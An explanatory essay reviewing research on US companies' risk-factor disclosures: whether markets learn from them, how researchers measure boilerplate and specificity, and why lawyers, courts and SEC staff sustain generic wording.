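The researchers admit that their measure of default risk is imperfect, so they cannot fully separate the part of the spread that pays for default risk from the part that pays for uncertainty. Their sample also ends in 2007. A lower payment for uncertainty means that sellers felt better informed, but they may still have misjudged the risk. Chiu and colleagues cite a critic who thought the risk factors in Lehman Brothers' 2007 annual report gave little idea of the bank's exposure shortly before it failed.

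### Why a change can carry news

An investor who read last year's risk factors already knows most of this year's. Companies seldom remove a warning once they have published it, according to Nelson and Pritchard (cited in Campbell and colleagues), so old text accumulates. The length of a section therefore depends partly on how cautious the company's lawyers are and how long they have been adding to it.

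A new warning is more informative than a repeated one, because somebody at the company had to decide that this year's filing needed it. If the electric bicycle company repeats 25 old risk factors and adds a paragraph about its only battery supplier, the section grows by only a few percent, but the new paragraph contains nearly all the news. A deletion can also be informative, since companies have little legal reason to make one. It may mean that a danger has passed or that the company has left a line of business.

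Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021), in *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, built a test on this idea. The SEC requires a descriptive heading for each risk factor, so their software could identify the headings a company had added or removed from one year to the next. Using filings from 2006 to 2019, they compared the fifth of companies with the most changes to the fifth with the fewest, after matching the two groups on other characteristics.

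Their outcome, the variance risk premium, comes from the options market. Investors can use options to insure against large swings in a share price, and the cost of that insurance implies a forecast of how large the swings will be. The forecast is usually higher than the actual volatility, and the difference is the premium investors pay because they are unsure how volatile the share will be.

The premium therefore measures uncertainty about how risky a stock is, not the risk itself. For example, if everyone knows that a drug company's shares will jump or collapse when it announces a trial result in June, the shares are very risky, but investors have a fairly good idea of how risky.

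Companies that changed more of their risk factors had a lower premium. Neither the word counts that earlier researchers used nor the overall change in the section's text was significantly related to the premium. In a 2022 post of the same title for Duke University, the researchers add that the result held for additions and removals separately. It was strongest for risk factors that moved the most places up or down the list, which companies generally arrange by importance.

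The post also claims that matching "ensures" that the effect comes from the risk factors. I doubt it, because matching can only control for characteristics the researchers measured. A company that rewrites its risk factors after an eventful year has probably also discussed that year with investors on earnings calls, and those calls would reduce uncertainty too.

Not every change reflects something managers have learned about their business. Lyle and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Brown and others, who found that companies revise their risk factors after the SEC questions a competitor's risk factors. These revisions should weaken the signal, so the relationship might be stronger if researchers could exclude them.

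Another approach is to check whether the warnings come true, regardless of how prices react. Gaulin (2017), also cited by Lyle and colleagues, argues that newly added risk factors help predict bad results such as losses and falling earnings. If so, the text contains information whether or not anybody traded on it.

### Information that prices miss at first

Investors may overlook much of what companies disclose in risk factors. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) tracked changes in the wording of US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. They built a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in companies whose wording had barely changed and bet against those whose wording had changed a lot.

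The portfolio earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk would predict, or over 22% a year. The extra return was smaller when the researchers weighted companies by market value. *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts it at 0.34 to 0.58 points a month, or about 4% to 7% a year.

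Changes to the risk-factor section were among the most informative, as were changes in wording about lawsuits, the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Changes in annual reports also helped predict later earnings, profitability and bankruptcies.

Cohen and colleagues found no market reaction when companies filed the changed reports. The returns came later, when the same information emerged through news, events or earnings, and this delay gives the paper its title. Cohen's favorite example, in Harvard Magazine's *A key to the markets?*, is Apple, which warned about the US trade war with China in its 2018 annual report. The share price did not plunge until weeks later, when Apple made a separate announcement. Cohen says anyone who had read the filing and sold in time could have avoided or profited from a fall of about 10%.

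A single well-chosen example proves little, and investors would earn less than the hypothetical portfolio because short selling and frequent trading cost money. The sample also starts ten years before Item 1A existed, and the main result concerns whole filings, not just risk factors. Still, higher risk doesn't explain the result well, because investors normally demand higher returns for holding riskier shares, and the shares of companies that changed their reports earned lower returns.

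### Who reads the filings?

If enough traders had compared each filing with the previous one, prices would have moved on the day of filing. The delay suggests that few traders did, or that those who did had too little money to move prices.

Changes in annual reports are hard to spot. By 2014, the reports were more than six times as long as in 1995, according to NBER. Most companies do not explain how a report differs from the last one, so readers have to compare the two themselves. The researchers found that investors respond better when a company does explain the differences. They also suggested to Harvard Magazine that people trained in finance may prefer figures such as earnings per share to paragraphs of text.

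Quarterly reports provide a test of this explanation. Their risk-factor sections are supposed to contain only material changes, so readers don't have to search for what is new. Filzen's *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies with updates had lower abnormal returns around the filing date than companies without them. Investors seem able to react promptly when changes are pointed out to them.

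The annual results are harder to reconcile. Campbell and colleagues found that share prices fell in the three days around filing, while Cohen and colleagues found no announcement effect. The first study measured the unexpected amount of risk language, and the second measured how much a report's wording had changed. Prices may also move partly at filing and partly later. An earlier working paper by Li (2008), on filings from before the SEC created Item 1A, offers some support for this. According to Campbell and colleagues' summary, companies that used more risk words than before went on to earn less, and investors reacted too little or not at all. But a partial reaction would still produce a small effect at filing, so I don't think it settles the disagreement.

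The investors who read risk factors promptly may be a fairly select group. Institutions do most of the trading in credit default swaps, and the companies with traded swaps are mostly large. Chiu and colleagues had thought that these institutions might ignore risk factors because they often have private information about borrowers, but the institutions appear to have learned from the public text anyway. In the options study, too, the effect was stronger for larger companies and for those that filed earlier in the year, according to the Duke University post. This may be because more professionals follow large companies, and because they have more time to read early filings.

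An ordinary shareholder could still benefit without reading the filing if professionals read it and trade on it until the price is about right. But if the price adjusts slowly, anyone who buys in the meantime pays too much, even though the warning was public.

### Evidence that the section became less useful

The two studies most favorable to Item 1A as a whole use early data. The data in Campbell and colleagues end at fiscal year 2008, and those in Chiu and colleagues end at 2007. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that risk-factor discussions became less relevant after the 2008 financial crisis and that market reactions to them weakened. Lyle and colleagues treat this study as a direct challenge to the view that the section is informative.

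There are at least two plausible reasons for a decline. The crisis may have frightened companies into adding warnings whether or not their own risks had grown, so a longer section would no longer indicate a riskier company. Or the section may have been most useful when it was new, because a company's first Item 1A could cover every risk it had never described before, while later ones could add only what had happened since. The first section had five times the effect of later ones on swap spreads, which fits the second explanation. That difference appeared before the crisis, so fear of another crisis cannot explain it.

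The options study extends to 2019 and still finds a benefit from added and removed risk factors, but none from word counts. I think the section's length lost much of its value as a signal, while changes to the section remained informative. This comparison is loose because the studies measured different outcomes over different years. A better test would track old and new risk factors separately, against the same market measure, from 2005 onward.

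### What a price reaction cannot show

Even a price reaction caused entirely by the risk-factor section would show only that some investors learned something from it, not that the company wrote it for them.

Warnings written only to protect a company from lawsuits would also track risk, because lawsuits are more likely at companies with volatile shares and serious problems. The match that Campbell and colleagues found between debt and debt warnings is therefore what one would expect whether managers were trying to inform investors or lawyers were trying to limit liability.

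Campbell and colleagues use managers' fear of lawsuits to explain why they would write informative risk factors. Their example is a suit that accused Credit Suisse of concealing its exposure to mortgage-backed securities. The complaint relied heavily on a letter in which the SEC had criticized the bank's 2007 annual report, including its risk factors. Credit Suisse settled in 2011 for $70 million. A company that wants to avoid a similar settlement has a reason to describe its real risks, even if it doesn't care about informing shareholders.

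The lack of a reaction is also ambiguous. Investors may have already known about the risk, in which case the warning was accurate but came too late to inform them. Or they may have overlooked a useful warning, as *Lazy Prices* suggests.

Researchers also struggle to show that the text itself caused a reaction, because they cannot assign risk factors to companies at random, and the events that lead a company to write a new warning often move its share price as well. Studies can reduce this problem by measuring reactions over short windows, comparing matched companies or using the sudden start of the 2005 rule, but none of these methods removes it.

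Finally, the results are averages over whole sections and thousands of companies, so most of the text could still be boilerplate. Suppose 20 of a company's 22 risk factors would fit any of its competitors. Investors who find the other two may learn something valuable and trade on it. A researcher who saw the price move would then count the section as informative, even if many other readers gave up before reaching those two.

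## How is boilerplate measured, and does specific wording inform more?

Researchers have to examine the wording of warnings to separate informative ones from boilerplate. They mostly use software that counts specific details, phrases shared with other companies, total words, or words carried over from last year's filing. These measures often give different results. In the main study of specificity, more specific risk factors were associated with slightly larger market reactions and with better risk judgments by one bank's analysts.

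### Counting names and amounts

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, turned the SEC's objection to generic risk factors into a number. They ran each Item 1A section through named-entity recognition, software that finds particular items in ordinary text and labels them by type. They counted seven types: people, places, organizations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times. The formula is:

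specificity = number of labeled items ÷ number of words

The score is the number of specific items divided by the number of words, leaving out filler such as "the" and "of". "Microsoft" and "China" count as specific items, but "a supplier" and "a region" do not. Risk-factor sections scored 0.054 on average, or about five items per 100 words. The rest of the 10-K scored much higher, at about 0.19, although you would expect more dates and dollar amounts in a discussion of financial results.

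To check the measure, Hope and colleagues had accounting students rate risk-factor sections from 1 (not specific at all) to 5 (very specific). Over 94 ratings, the correlation with the software's scores was a respectable 0.51, but the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the students' ratings. The test was also somewhat circular, because the instructions defined specific text as text that could not apply to other companies, but the sample sentences with higher ratings mainly had more names and figures, which are what the software counts.

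One of the paper's examples of a highly specific section comes from Williams Controls, which made parts for heavy trucks. One sentence gives the percentage of sales that went to Volvo, Paccar, Freightliner, Navistar and Caterpillar in each of three years. But a paragraph on suppliers in the same section names none and would fit almost any manufacturer, so a section can score high for specificity and still contain a good deal of boilerplate.

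### Looking for shared phrases

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, measured boilerplate by looking for wording that many companies use. Their procedure has four steps:

1. List every sequence of four consecutive words within a sentence, across the annual reports from a company's home country.
2. Flag each sentence with a sequence that appears in at least 60% of those reports.
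3. Remove the flag if the sentence also has a sequence that appears in more than 80% of the country's reports, or in at least 75% of reports from all countries.
4. Divide the number of words in the sentences that are still flagged by the total number of words.

The third step exempts the most common sequences because the researchers found that they were mostly harmless phrases, such as "as a result of", or text that regulations require.

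They applied the measure to 87,608 English-language annual reports from 42 countries, not including the United States. On average, 7% of a report's words were in boilerplate sentences. This figure covers whole reports, so it doesn't show how much of the risk-factor disclosure was boilerplate.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, adapted the method to US filings. They counted the words in any sentence containing a four-word sequence that at least 75% of companies used that year, with no upper cut-off. In the median 10-K, 29% of the words were in such sentences. That share is about four times the one reported for foreign companies, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different rules on different documents.

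### Length and similarity

Length is the simplest measure:

length = total number of words

Researchers often use the logarithm of a filing's word count, so that doubling a short text counts the same as doubling a long one. The word count itself depends on which parts of the filing they include. Dyer and colleagues found that the median 10-K roughly doubled, from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013, whereas NBER reports a sixfold increase over nearly the same period. Dyer and colleagues had removed lines of figures, graphics and attached data files, which may explain part of the difference.

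Specificity scores are also comparable only within a study. Dyer and colleagues used the same labeling software as Hope and colleagues but got a score of about 0.05 for the whole 10-K, while Hope and colleagues got 0.19.

There are two common ways to measure how much a text resembles last year's. Dyer and colleagues look for long repeated phrases, and call the result stickiness:

stickiness = words in sentences that repeat at least eight consecutive words from last year's report ÷ total words

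In the median 10-K, stickiness was 67%. The other measure, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears in two texts and ignores the order of the words:

cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

A and B are lists of word counts, one for each text. A · B is the sum of the products of the two counts for each word. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Two texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0.

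If a company wrote "our battery supplier may fail" last year and "our battery supplier has failed" this year, each sentence would have five distinct words, three of them shared, for a similarity of 3 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.6. If the software first drops "our" and "has" as filler and treats "failed" as a form of "fail", the score rises to 0.87. In a section of several thousand words, this edit would hardly change the score, although it turns a possible event into one that has happened. Cohen and colleagues used similarity measures to identify the rewritten reports that tended to precede poor returns, and such measures would easily miss an edit this small.

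Although Lang and Stice-Lawrence counted widely shared phrases against a company, the same paper counted shared vocabulary in its favor. They calculated each report's cosine similarity to those of up to 30 companies of similar size in the same industry. They called this measure comparability and expected it to help investors, because companies that describe similar businesses in similar terms are easier to compare.

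### When the measures disagree

A generic version of the electric bicycle company's warning about its battery supplier might read:

> We buy a key component from one supplier. If that supplier fails, our business and results of operations could suffer.

A specific version, with an invented supplier, might read:

> We buy every battery from Korvane in Poland under a supply contract that ends in June 2027. If Korvane fails, our production could stop and our sales could fall by $150 million.

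The first version has 12 non-filler words and no labeled items, so its specificity is 0. The second has 20 non-filler words and five labeled items: Korvane (twice), Poland, June 2027 and $150 million. Its specificity is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25, almost five times the average for real risk-factor sections.

The shared-phrase measure ranks the two versions in the same order. If at least 75% of 10-Ks contain the sequence "and results of operations", the US rule counts the second sentence of the generic version as boilerplate. That makes 12 of the generic version's 20 words boilerplate, or 60%. The specific version has no stock phrases and scores 0%.

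Now suppose the company wrote this instead:

> Our only battery maker has stopped answering our calls, and no other maker's pack fits our frames.

This version is the most alarming of the three, and no other company would write it. It has no boilerplate, but its specificity is 0, the same as the generic version's, because it names nothing.

The opposite can happen too:

> We must comply with the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission and Nasdaq.

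Thousands of companies could publish that sentence unchanged. It still scores higher on specificity than the warning about Korvane, because it names two organizations in only seven words.

| Passage | Specificity | Boilerplate (US rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic supplier warning | 0 ÷ 12 = 0 | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Specific supplier warning | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 | 0% |
| Supplier not answering calls | 0 ÷ 9 = 0 | 0% |
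| SEC and Nasdaq rules | 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 | 14 ÷ 14 = 100% |

The two boilerplate rules can also disagree. Nearly every 10-K contains the four-word sequence "Securities and Exchange Commission", so the US rule classifies the last passage as entirely boilerplate, whereas the international rule would exempt it because the phrase is so common.

### Do investors react more to specific wording?

Hope and colleagues tested whether specificity matters to investors, using 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. They measured the size of each company's abnormal return in the three days around filing but ignored its direction, because a specific warning might reveal that a company is riskier or safer than investors thought. They expected more specific text to cause larger price moves.

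Prices moved more when the risk factors were more specific. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity, or roughly three more labeled items per 100 words, went with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, compared with an average move of about 4%. For a company worth $640 million, the extra movement is about half a million dollars. Abnormal trading volume was also about 2 percentage points higher, but this result was only borderline significant.

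These estimates account for many other differences, including the amount of risk language, the length of the 10-K and the specificity of the rest of the filing. The researchers also found that the fall in share prices that Campbell and colleagues had linked to risk terms was larger when the risk-factor section was more specific.

Money amounts and dates contributed most to the result. When the researchers split the items into two groups, figures and dates had a significant effect, but the names of people, places and organizations did not. The evidence is weakest for details like a company naming Microsoft as its supplier, which is the example the paper uses to introduce its measure.

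Companies that write specific risk factors might simply be ones whose shares move more when they file. To check this, Hope and colleagues tested whether each company's specificity score from its 2006 report predicted its price moves from 2001 to 2004, before Item 1A existed. They found no significant relationship, which they took as reassurance. But the test used only 4,158 observations, and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

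Specific wording can also help competitors. Companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specific risk factors, presumably because they had more to hide from rivals. Specificity was linked to price moves only among companies that reported no such spending, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant only for trading volume, not for prices.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that, outside the United States, companies whose reports had less boilerplate and were easier to read tended to have more easily traded shares, more analysts following them and more institutional owners. They combined boilerplate and readability into a single score for these tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of boilerplate. They also caution that their results are mostly correlations. A company that attracts professional investors may write better reports because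 those investors demand them.

### Do specific risk factors help analysts?

Share prices show that investors reacted, but not whether they understood the risks any better. Hope and colleagues tested understanding with forecasts from Morgan Stanley, which since 2007 has required its analysts to value each company under three scenarios. For example, an analyst might value a share a year from now at $100 in the base case, $130 if things go well and $67 if they go badly. The gap between the good and bad cases is 63% of the base case, the average in the study.

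An analyst who understands a company's risks should give a wider range when the outcome is harder to predict. Wider ranges should therefore go with larger differences between the actual return and the one the base case implied.

The researchers collected 627 sets of forecasts by hand, 260 for companies in the top fifth for specificity and 367 for companies in the bottom fifth. In the top group, a range 10 percentage points wider was associated with a forecast error about 1.6 points larger. In the bottom group, the increase was about 0.5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Analysts seem to have judged their uncertainty better when companies gave more detail.

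Hope and colleagues write that specific risk factors went with smaller forecast errors, but the estimate behind that statement is not statistically significant (t = −1.39) and describes a hypothetical company whose good and bad cases are identical. At the average range between those cases, the same model implies slightly larger errors for companies with specific risk factors.

The analysts' ranges were about 3 percentage points narrower for companies with more specific risk disclosures, but the result was borderline. Some businesses may also have risks that are easier to quantify, which would make it easier both for their lawyers to write specific disclosures and for analysts to give narrow ranges. All the forecasts came from one bank, as the researchers acknowledge.

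### Reading 1,100 risk factors

People can also classify the text by reading it. In a 2016 review for the Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute, the accounting firm Ernst & Young covered about 1,100 risk factors from the five largest US companies in each of ten industries. Jon Lukomnik, the institute's director, sent the review to the SEC.

The reviewers recorded whether each risk factor contained four kinds of information:

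| Information | Share of risk factors |
|---|---|
| How the risk could affect the company | 91% |
| Specific details, such as numbers, products, markets or named people | 35% |
| What the company does to manage the risk | 20% |
| How the risk is changing | 19% |

Almost two-thirds of the risk factors contained no specific detail, even though one detail in a long passage could be enough for it to count as specific. The share with specific details ranged from 22% at energy companies to 47% at health care companies. The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers found most descriptions of effects vague, such as a statement that a risk could reduce demand or profitability.

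Companies described what they were doing about a risk most often when the topic was cybersecurity. In Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, Lukomnik calls it the "one ray of hope". But while at least half of the cybersecurity risk factors in every industry mentioned safeguards, no more than a quarter contained specific details. The review's examples of more concrete safeguards include passwords, encryption and backup systems, which nearly every large company has, so a description of safeguards can still be boilerplate.

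The review describes what 50 very large companies wrote in one year. It did not test whether investors learned more from the detailed risk factors, and smaller companies may write differently.

### Details that add nothing

Hope and colleagues found that the average risk-factor section grew from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011, while average specificity fell from 5.57% to 5.22%. Companies added specific details but added other words faster. A regulator might be tempted to set a minimum specificity score.

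Companies could meet such a target without telling investors anything useful. Suppose the bicycle company added this sentence to its specific warning: "Korvane was founded in 1998 in Gdansk by Anna Nowak." The warning's specificity would rise from 0.25 to 0.35 because the sentence has four labeled items in six words, not counting filler words. Investors would know no more about the danger of losing the supplier. A statement that the company has no agreement with another battery maker would be more useful, but it would lower the score because it contains no labeled items.

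A name in a risk factor can matter to investors. Hope and colleagues mention a 2015 lawsuit in which shareholders of Wayfair, an online furniture seller, complained that its risk factors had not named its competitor Overstock. The software identifies names but does not measure whether they matter to investors.

Standard wording can also be useful. Dyer and colleagues point out that it may make unusual disclosures easier to spot, and that the same text may be more useful to inexperienced investors than to professionals. They caution that their measures do not directly show whether a disclosure is useful, and suggest experiments and surveys to find out how people use the text.

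None of the measures depends on whether a statement is true. Hope and colleagues assume that companies can withhold details but cannot give false or misleading ones. The bicycle company would violate that assumption if it named Korvane, its country and the contract's end date but concealed that the factory had already closed, and its warning would still score 0.25.

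## Why do companies keep writing boilerplate?

Companies keep writing boilerplate largely because the people who review it rarely object. Judges and SEC staff are less likely to fault risk factors that are long and full of standard wording. Copying another company's text also takes little effort, and deleting old text brings little reward. Investors do seem to penalize generic text, but a company can overlook a slightly lower share price more easily than a lawsuit.

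A lawyer can copy a boilerplate warning into a filing in a few minutes, and the warning could save the company a lot of money. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (McClane, 2019) cites an average settlement of about $25 million, and a median of about $6 million, for securities class actions between 1996 and 2015. If an extra warning lowers the chance of paying an average settlement by one percentage point, its expected value to the company is roughly $250,000.

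### What judges and SEC staff accept

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, tested whether courts and the SEC give companies a reason to write boilerplate. For the courts, they used rulings from 2005 to 2015 on motions to dismiss lawsuits over forward-looking statements. At that stage, a judge decides whether the company's warnings were good enough for the safe harbor. For the SEC, they used comment letters, in which staff question parts of a filing or ask for changes.

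Both groups of reviewers were less likely to find risk factors inadequate when the text was longer and contained more boilerplate, even though both officially disapprove of boilerplate.

The main result was already in the 2018 working paper. Freewritings (2018), a blog from the law firm Mayer Brown, reported that standardized wording was less likely to draw criticism from either reviewer, and that SEC staff had very rarely asked a company to remove a generic risk. The published article also reports that when a judge accepts a company's wording as adequate, others in its industry borrow that wording more often, and that rulings on risk factors lead those companies to lengthen their own.

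"Boilerplate" can refer to length, standardized wording or vagueness, which have different legal effects. A long section is more likely to mention whatever eventually goes wrong, so length can help in court even if most of the text is useless. Standardized wording helps if a judge or an SEC reviewer has seen it before and found nothing wrong with it. Vagueness should not help at all, because the courts' stated test is whether a warning gives substantive information.

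Standardized wording can be specific. Suppose the electric bicycle company copies this sentence from a competitor: "Lithium-ion batteries can catch fire, and a recall could force us to stop selling our bicycles for months." Every company in the industry could publish it, so it doesn't help investors choose between them. But if a recall ruins the sales forecast, the company has warned of the exact cause, and a judge could reasonably accept the warning. Judges may therefore be applying their test properly and still rewarding text that investors find useless, because they compare a warning with what went wrong and not with other companies' warnings.

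### Does boilerplate win cases?

The court result is a correlation among companies that shareholders had already sued, and it could arise even if judges paid no attention to length. Large companies tend to have long risk-factor sections, and they can also afford large settlements, so plaintiffs' lawyers may be willing to bring weaker cases against them. For example, 60 of 100 suits against companies with long sections might be weak, compared with 30 of 100 against companies with short ones. If judges ignored length and found the warnings adequate in every weak case and in no strong one, they would still find long sections adequate 60% of the time and short ones 30%.

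Researchers can control for a company's size, but not for what the plaintiffs' lawyers privately thought of the case. The rulings could also understate, rather than overstate, how much protection a long risk-factor section gives. If the section discourages shareholders from suing, the suits that remain will be unusually strong.

The borrowing by other companies is better evidence about motive, because it suggests that lawyers read the rulings and believe, rightly or not, that accepted wording will protect their clients. Some of the lengthening may have a simpler cause. Lawsuits over data breaches, for example, tend to follow breaches, and the breaches alone would give the whole industry a reason to write more about the subject, even if no judge ever ruled.

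Marwaha (2023), in *Essays on Risk Factor Disclosures*, tried to get around the problem by using something companies do not control, the makeup of the federal appeals courts. Marwaha measured the chance that a randomly chosen three-judge panel in a company's circuit would have a majority appointed by Democratic presidents. Earlier research had linked such panels to a higher risk of companies losing shareholder suits. Companies wrote more complex risk factors where such a panel was more likely, and the effect was stronger for companies that were new, performing poorly or facing other bad news.

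This design comes closer to showing that fear of lawsuits changes the text, because a company's secrets and drafting costs do not depend on who appoints the judges. But Marwaha measured complexity rather than boilerplate, using sentence length and variety of words, and varied vocabulary is, if anything, the opposite of copied text. More complex risk factors were also associated with wider bid-ask spreads around the filing date, so investors seem to have found them harder to use. Marwaha found no such link for management's discussion of the year's results.

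McClane quotes an older finding by Nelson and Pritchard that companies at high risk of being sued revised their warnings more from year to year, apparently to avoid boilerplate that might not protect them. Fear of lawsuits may therefore be a better explanation for why companies add warnings than for why they leave old ones unchanged.

### What SEC staff ask for

The SEC could in principle offset the courts' influence, because its staff can criticize a filing without waiting for anyone to sue. Companies pay attention to this criticism. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) found that companies that had received no letter changed their next year's risk factors more if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers.

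After the industry leader received a comment, the other companies also wrote more about their own circumstances. The researchers measured this by removing content common to the industry or to companies generally and counting what was left. Companies that added more of this specific content were then less likely to receive a comment on their own risk factors.

That seems to contradict Cazier and colleagues, who found that boilerplate made criticism less likely. McClane's study of IPOs gives yet another answer:

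| Study | What the researchers measured | Relation to SEC comments |
|---|---|---|
| Cazier and colleagues | Length and boilerplate in risk factors | Staff less likely to find longer, more standard text inadequate |
| Brown and colleagues | Content particular to the company | Companies that added it were less likely to get a comment on risk factors |
| McClane | Text shared with recent prospectuses in the same industry | No significant link to the number of comments |

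The results conflict less than they seem to. A company can keep 25 standard risk factors and add two paragraphs about its own supplier. Its section would then be long, with plenty of standard wording and more company-specific content than before, and all three might make a reviewer less likely to complain. McClane's count is also much broader, because it includes comments on any subject. The SEC reviews every IPO prospectus, and the offerings in the study drew an average of 34 comments over four rounds of letters. A few comments about risk factors could easily go unnoticed in that total.

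If the 2018 working paper is right, SEC staff rarely tell a company to remove a generic risk. A company that receives a comment usually satisfies it by adding text, and the companies that copy its response add text too. Each revision may make the section more informative, but it leaves the old text in place.

### Copying as the cheap option

Lawyers usually base these documents on earlier ones. According to McClane, a company's lawyers start an IPO prospectus from those of similar companies that recently went public, then revise the text as they learn more about their client. McClane measured how much of the borrowed language remained in 2,751 IPOs from 1996 to 2015. The average prospectus shared 47% of its content with others from the same industry in the preceding year. The figure was 32% for risk factors and only 15% for the business description.

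Copying saves some money, mostly on lawyers' time. McClane found that each additional ten percentage points of boilerplate was associated with about $65,000 less in legal fees, on an average bill of roughly $850,000. But there was no significant saving in auditors' or underwriters' fees, and offerings with more boilerplate did not finish sooner or need fewer amendments.

The pandemic was an unusual test because companies had no established wording about Covid-19 to borrow in early 2020. Four law professors, Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard, examined the pandemic risk factors of 3,000 companies from January 2020 to the end of 2023. According to the law firm Allen Matkins, they found that companies copied the first disclosures in a "follow the leader" pattern and were slow to change the copied text even when the facts had changed. The professors concluded that companies write something individual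 only when they gain more from it than compliance.

Companies started copying each other's Covid-19 warnings before courts had much chance to rule on them, so judges' approval could not have been the reason. That makes convenience a more likely explanation, although nervous lawyers might also copy for safety, since a company that uses the same wording as everyone else is unlikely to be the only one sued for it.

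Changing a disclosure can also take more work than writing it did. In *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tucker, Smelcer and Xia explain that a revision to a mutual fund's disclosure has to get past the fund's legal and compliance staff, outside lawyers and independent directors, and that an SEC examiner who recognized the old wording may question the new. In 23,828 fund prospectuses from 2011 to 2022, about 80% of the language on strategy and risks was recycled from the year before. Funds run by the same company shared more wording with each other than with similar funds at other companies.

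The researchers defend this arrangement. The funds that rewrote their strategy descriptions most also made the largest changes to their portfolios, so an alert reader could treat new wording as a signal. Lyle and colleagues found something similar for companies' risk factors. The signal depends on most of the text staying the same. The defense is weaker for ordinary companies. Identical descriptions may be accurate for two funds that track the S&P 500, which are almost the same product, but are less likely to be accurate for two bicycle makers with different suppliers, debts and customers. The slow response to the pandemic also shows that wording can stay the same after the facts have changed.

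### Boilerplate instead of investigation

McClane prefers a less innocent explanation, which is that boilerplate in a finished document may be a sign that the company and its advisers never looked into the risks. Before the bicycle company can write that replacing its battery supplier would take nine months, somebody has to ask the purchasing department, check the contract and perhaps call other manufacturers. Nobody has to do any of this to write that supplier problems could harm the business.

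If so, investors should know less about companies whose prospectuses contain more boilerplate, and should want a discount. McClane measured the discount by underpricing, the rise in a share's price on its first day of trading, which shows how much more the company could have charged. Ten percentage points more boilerplate in the risk factors was associated with a first-day rise about 2.2 points larger. On the study's average offering of $106 million, that is roughly $2.3 million the company did not collect, far more than the $65,000 saved on lawyers. The same increase in boilerplate in management's discussion of results was associated with a loss of $5 million to $6 million.

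Underwriters were also more likely to raise the offer price after meeting investors when the risk factors contained more boilerplate, which suggests that they had started with a poor idea of what the company was worth. Companies with more boilerplate in the prospectus as a whole had wider bid-ask spreads on the first day of trading, and this difference shrank over the next two months as information reached the market from other sources.

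The company may not be the one deciding to accept such a bad trade. Underwriters typically earn a 7% commission, so when shares sell for $5 million too little, the underwriter loses $350,000 and the company loses the rest. The underwriter can also give the cheap shares to favored clients, who may repay it with future business. It also has better defenses than the company if shareholders sue. An underwriter might sensibly prefer a quick investigation and a low price, and a company going public for the first time might not notice.

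None of this proves that boilerplate causes the discount. Companies that are hard to value might use more standard language and would sell at a discount anyway. McClane controlled for size, age, industry, year and, in separate tests, the underwriter and the law firm, and got similar results after matching companies that seemed equally likely to use boilerplate. But nobody observed how much the advisers investigated. Lower legal fees could mean that the lawyers asked fewer questions, or only that they spent less time drafting.

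McClane also found that ten percentage points more boilerplate in the risk factors was associated with a 1.6 to 2.5 percentage point higher chance of a federal securities suit within three years. Boilerplate can still protect companies in court, because McClane studied whether companies were sued, while Cazier and colleagues studied how judges ruled once they were. Boilerplate could leave more investors surprised and angry while still helping the company get the case dismissed. The statutory safe harbor also excludes IPOs, so a standard warning offers less protection there than in an annual report.

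Half of the furniture seller Wayfair's risk factors contained language copied from other companies' recent offerings, and Wayfair did not name Overstock as a competitor. Its shares fell more than 11% on the day analysts drew attention to the omission, and shareholders sued. McClane presents the case as a warning about boilerplate, and for investors it was, but the judge dismissed the suit in 2016. The copying did not visibly save Wayfair money, since its legal bill was about normal for its law firm.

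### Keeping secrets

Hope and colleagues found that research-heavy companies wrote less specific risk factors, which suggests that some companies write vaguely to keep secrets. Both competitors and suppliers can read the filings. If the bicycle company discloses that it has no other source of batteries and would need nine months to find one, its supplier learns that it can raise the price. A competitor might learn which manufacturer to sign to an exclusive contract.

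Companies may leave out details to keep them secret, but secrecy does not explain most of what critics call boilerplate. Warning that a recession could reduce sales, or that the company depends on its managers, does not protect trade secrets. A company worried only about competitors would omit such warnings.

### Telling the explanations apart

Much of the evidence fits nearly every explanation. Companies could be keeping old warnings year after year because they fear lawsuits, because getting a change approved takes effort, because the SEC hasn't commented on the generic text, or because nobody has checked whether the warnings are still true. Vague passages about suppliers could come from caution, secrecy or haste.

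The more useful findings are those that only one explanation predicts. Cazier and colleagues found that lawyers favor wording that a judge has just accepted, which they would have no reason to do if copying were only a way to save time. The early Covid-19 warnings varied much less than they should have if companies copied only what courts had approved. Neither convenience nor secrecy easily explains Marwaha's appeals-court results. The discount on IPO shares suggests that boilerplate accompanies missing information, but the discount cannot show whether the company failed to look for that information or chose not to reveal it.

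Marwaha found that risk-factor disclosures changed in the year a new chief executive arrived, and that their tone became more negative and uncertain. The effect was stronger when the new executive owned more of the company's shares, but no stronger at companies facing a higher risk of lawsuits. Investors did not seem to learn anything from the changes. So managers can get the text rewritten when they want to, and lawyers' caution does not fully explain the boilerplate. A new chief executive may want to disclose possible problems before anyone can blame the new management for them.

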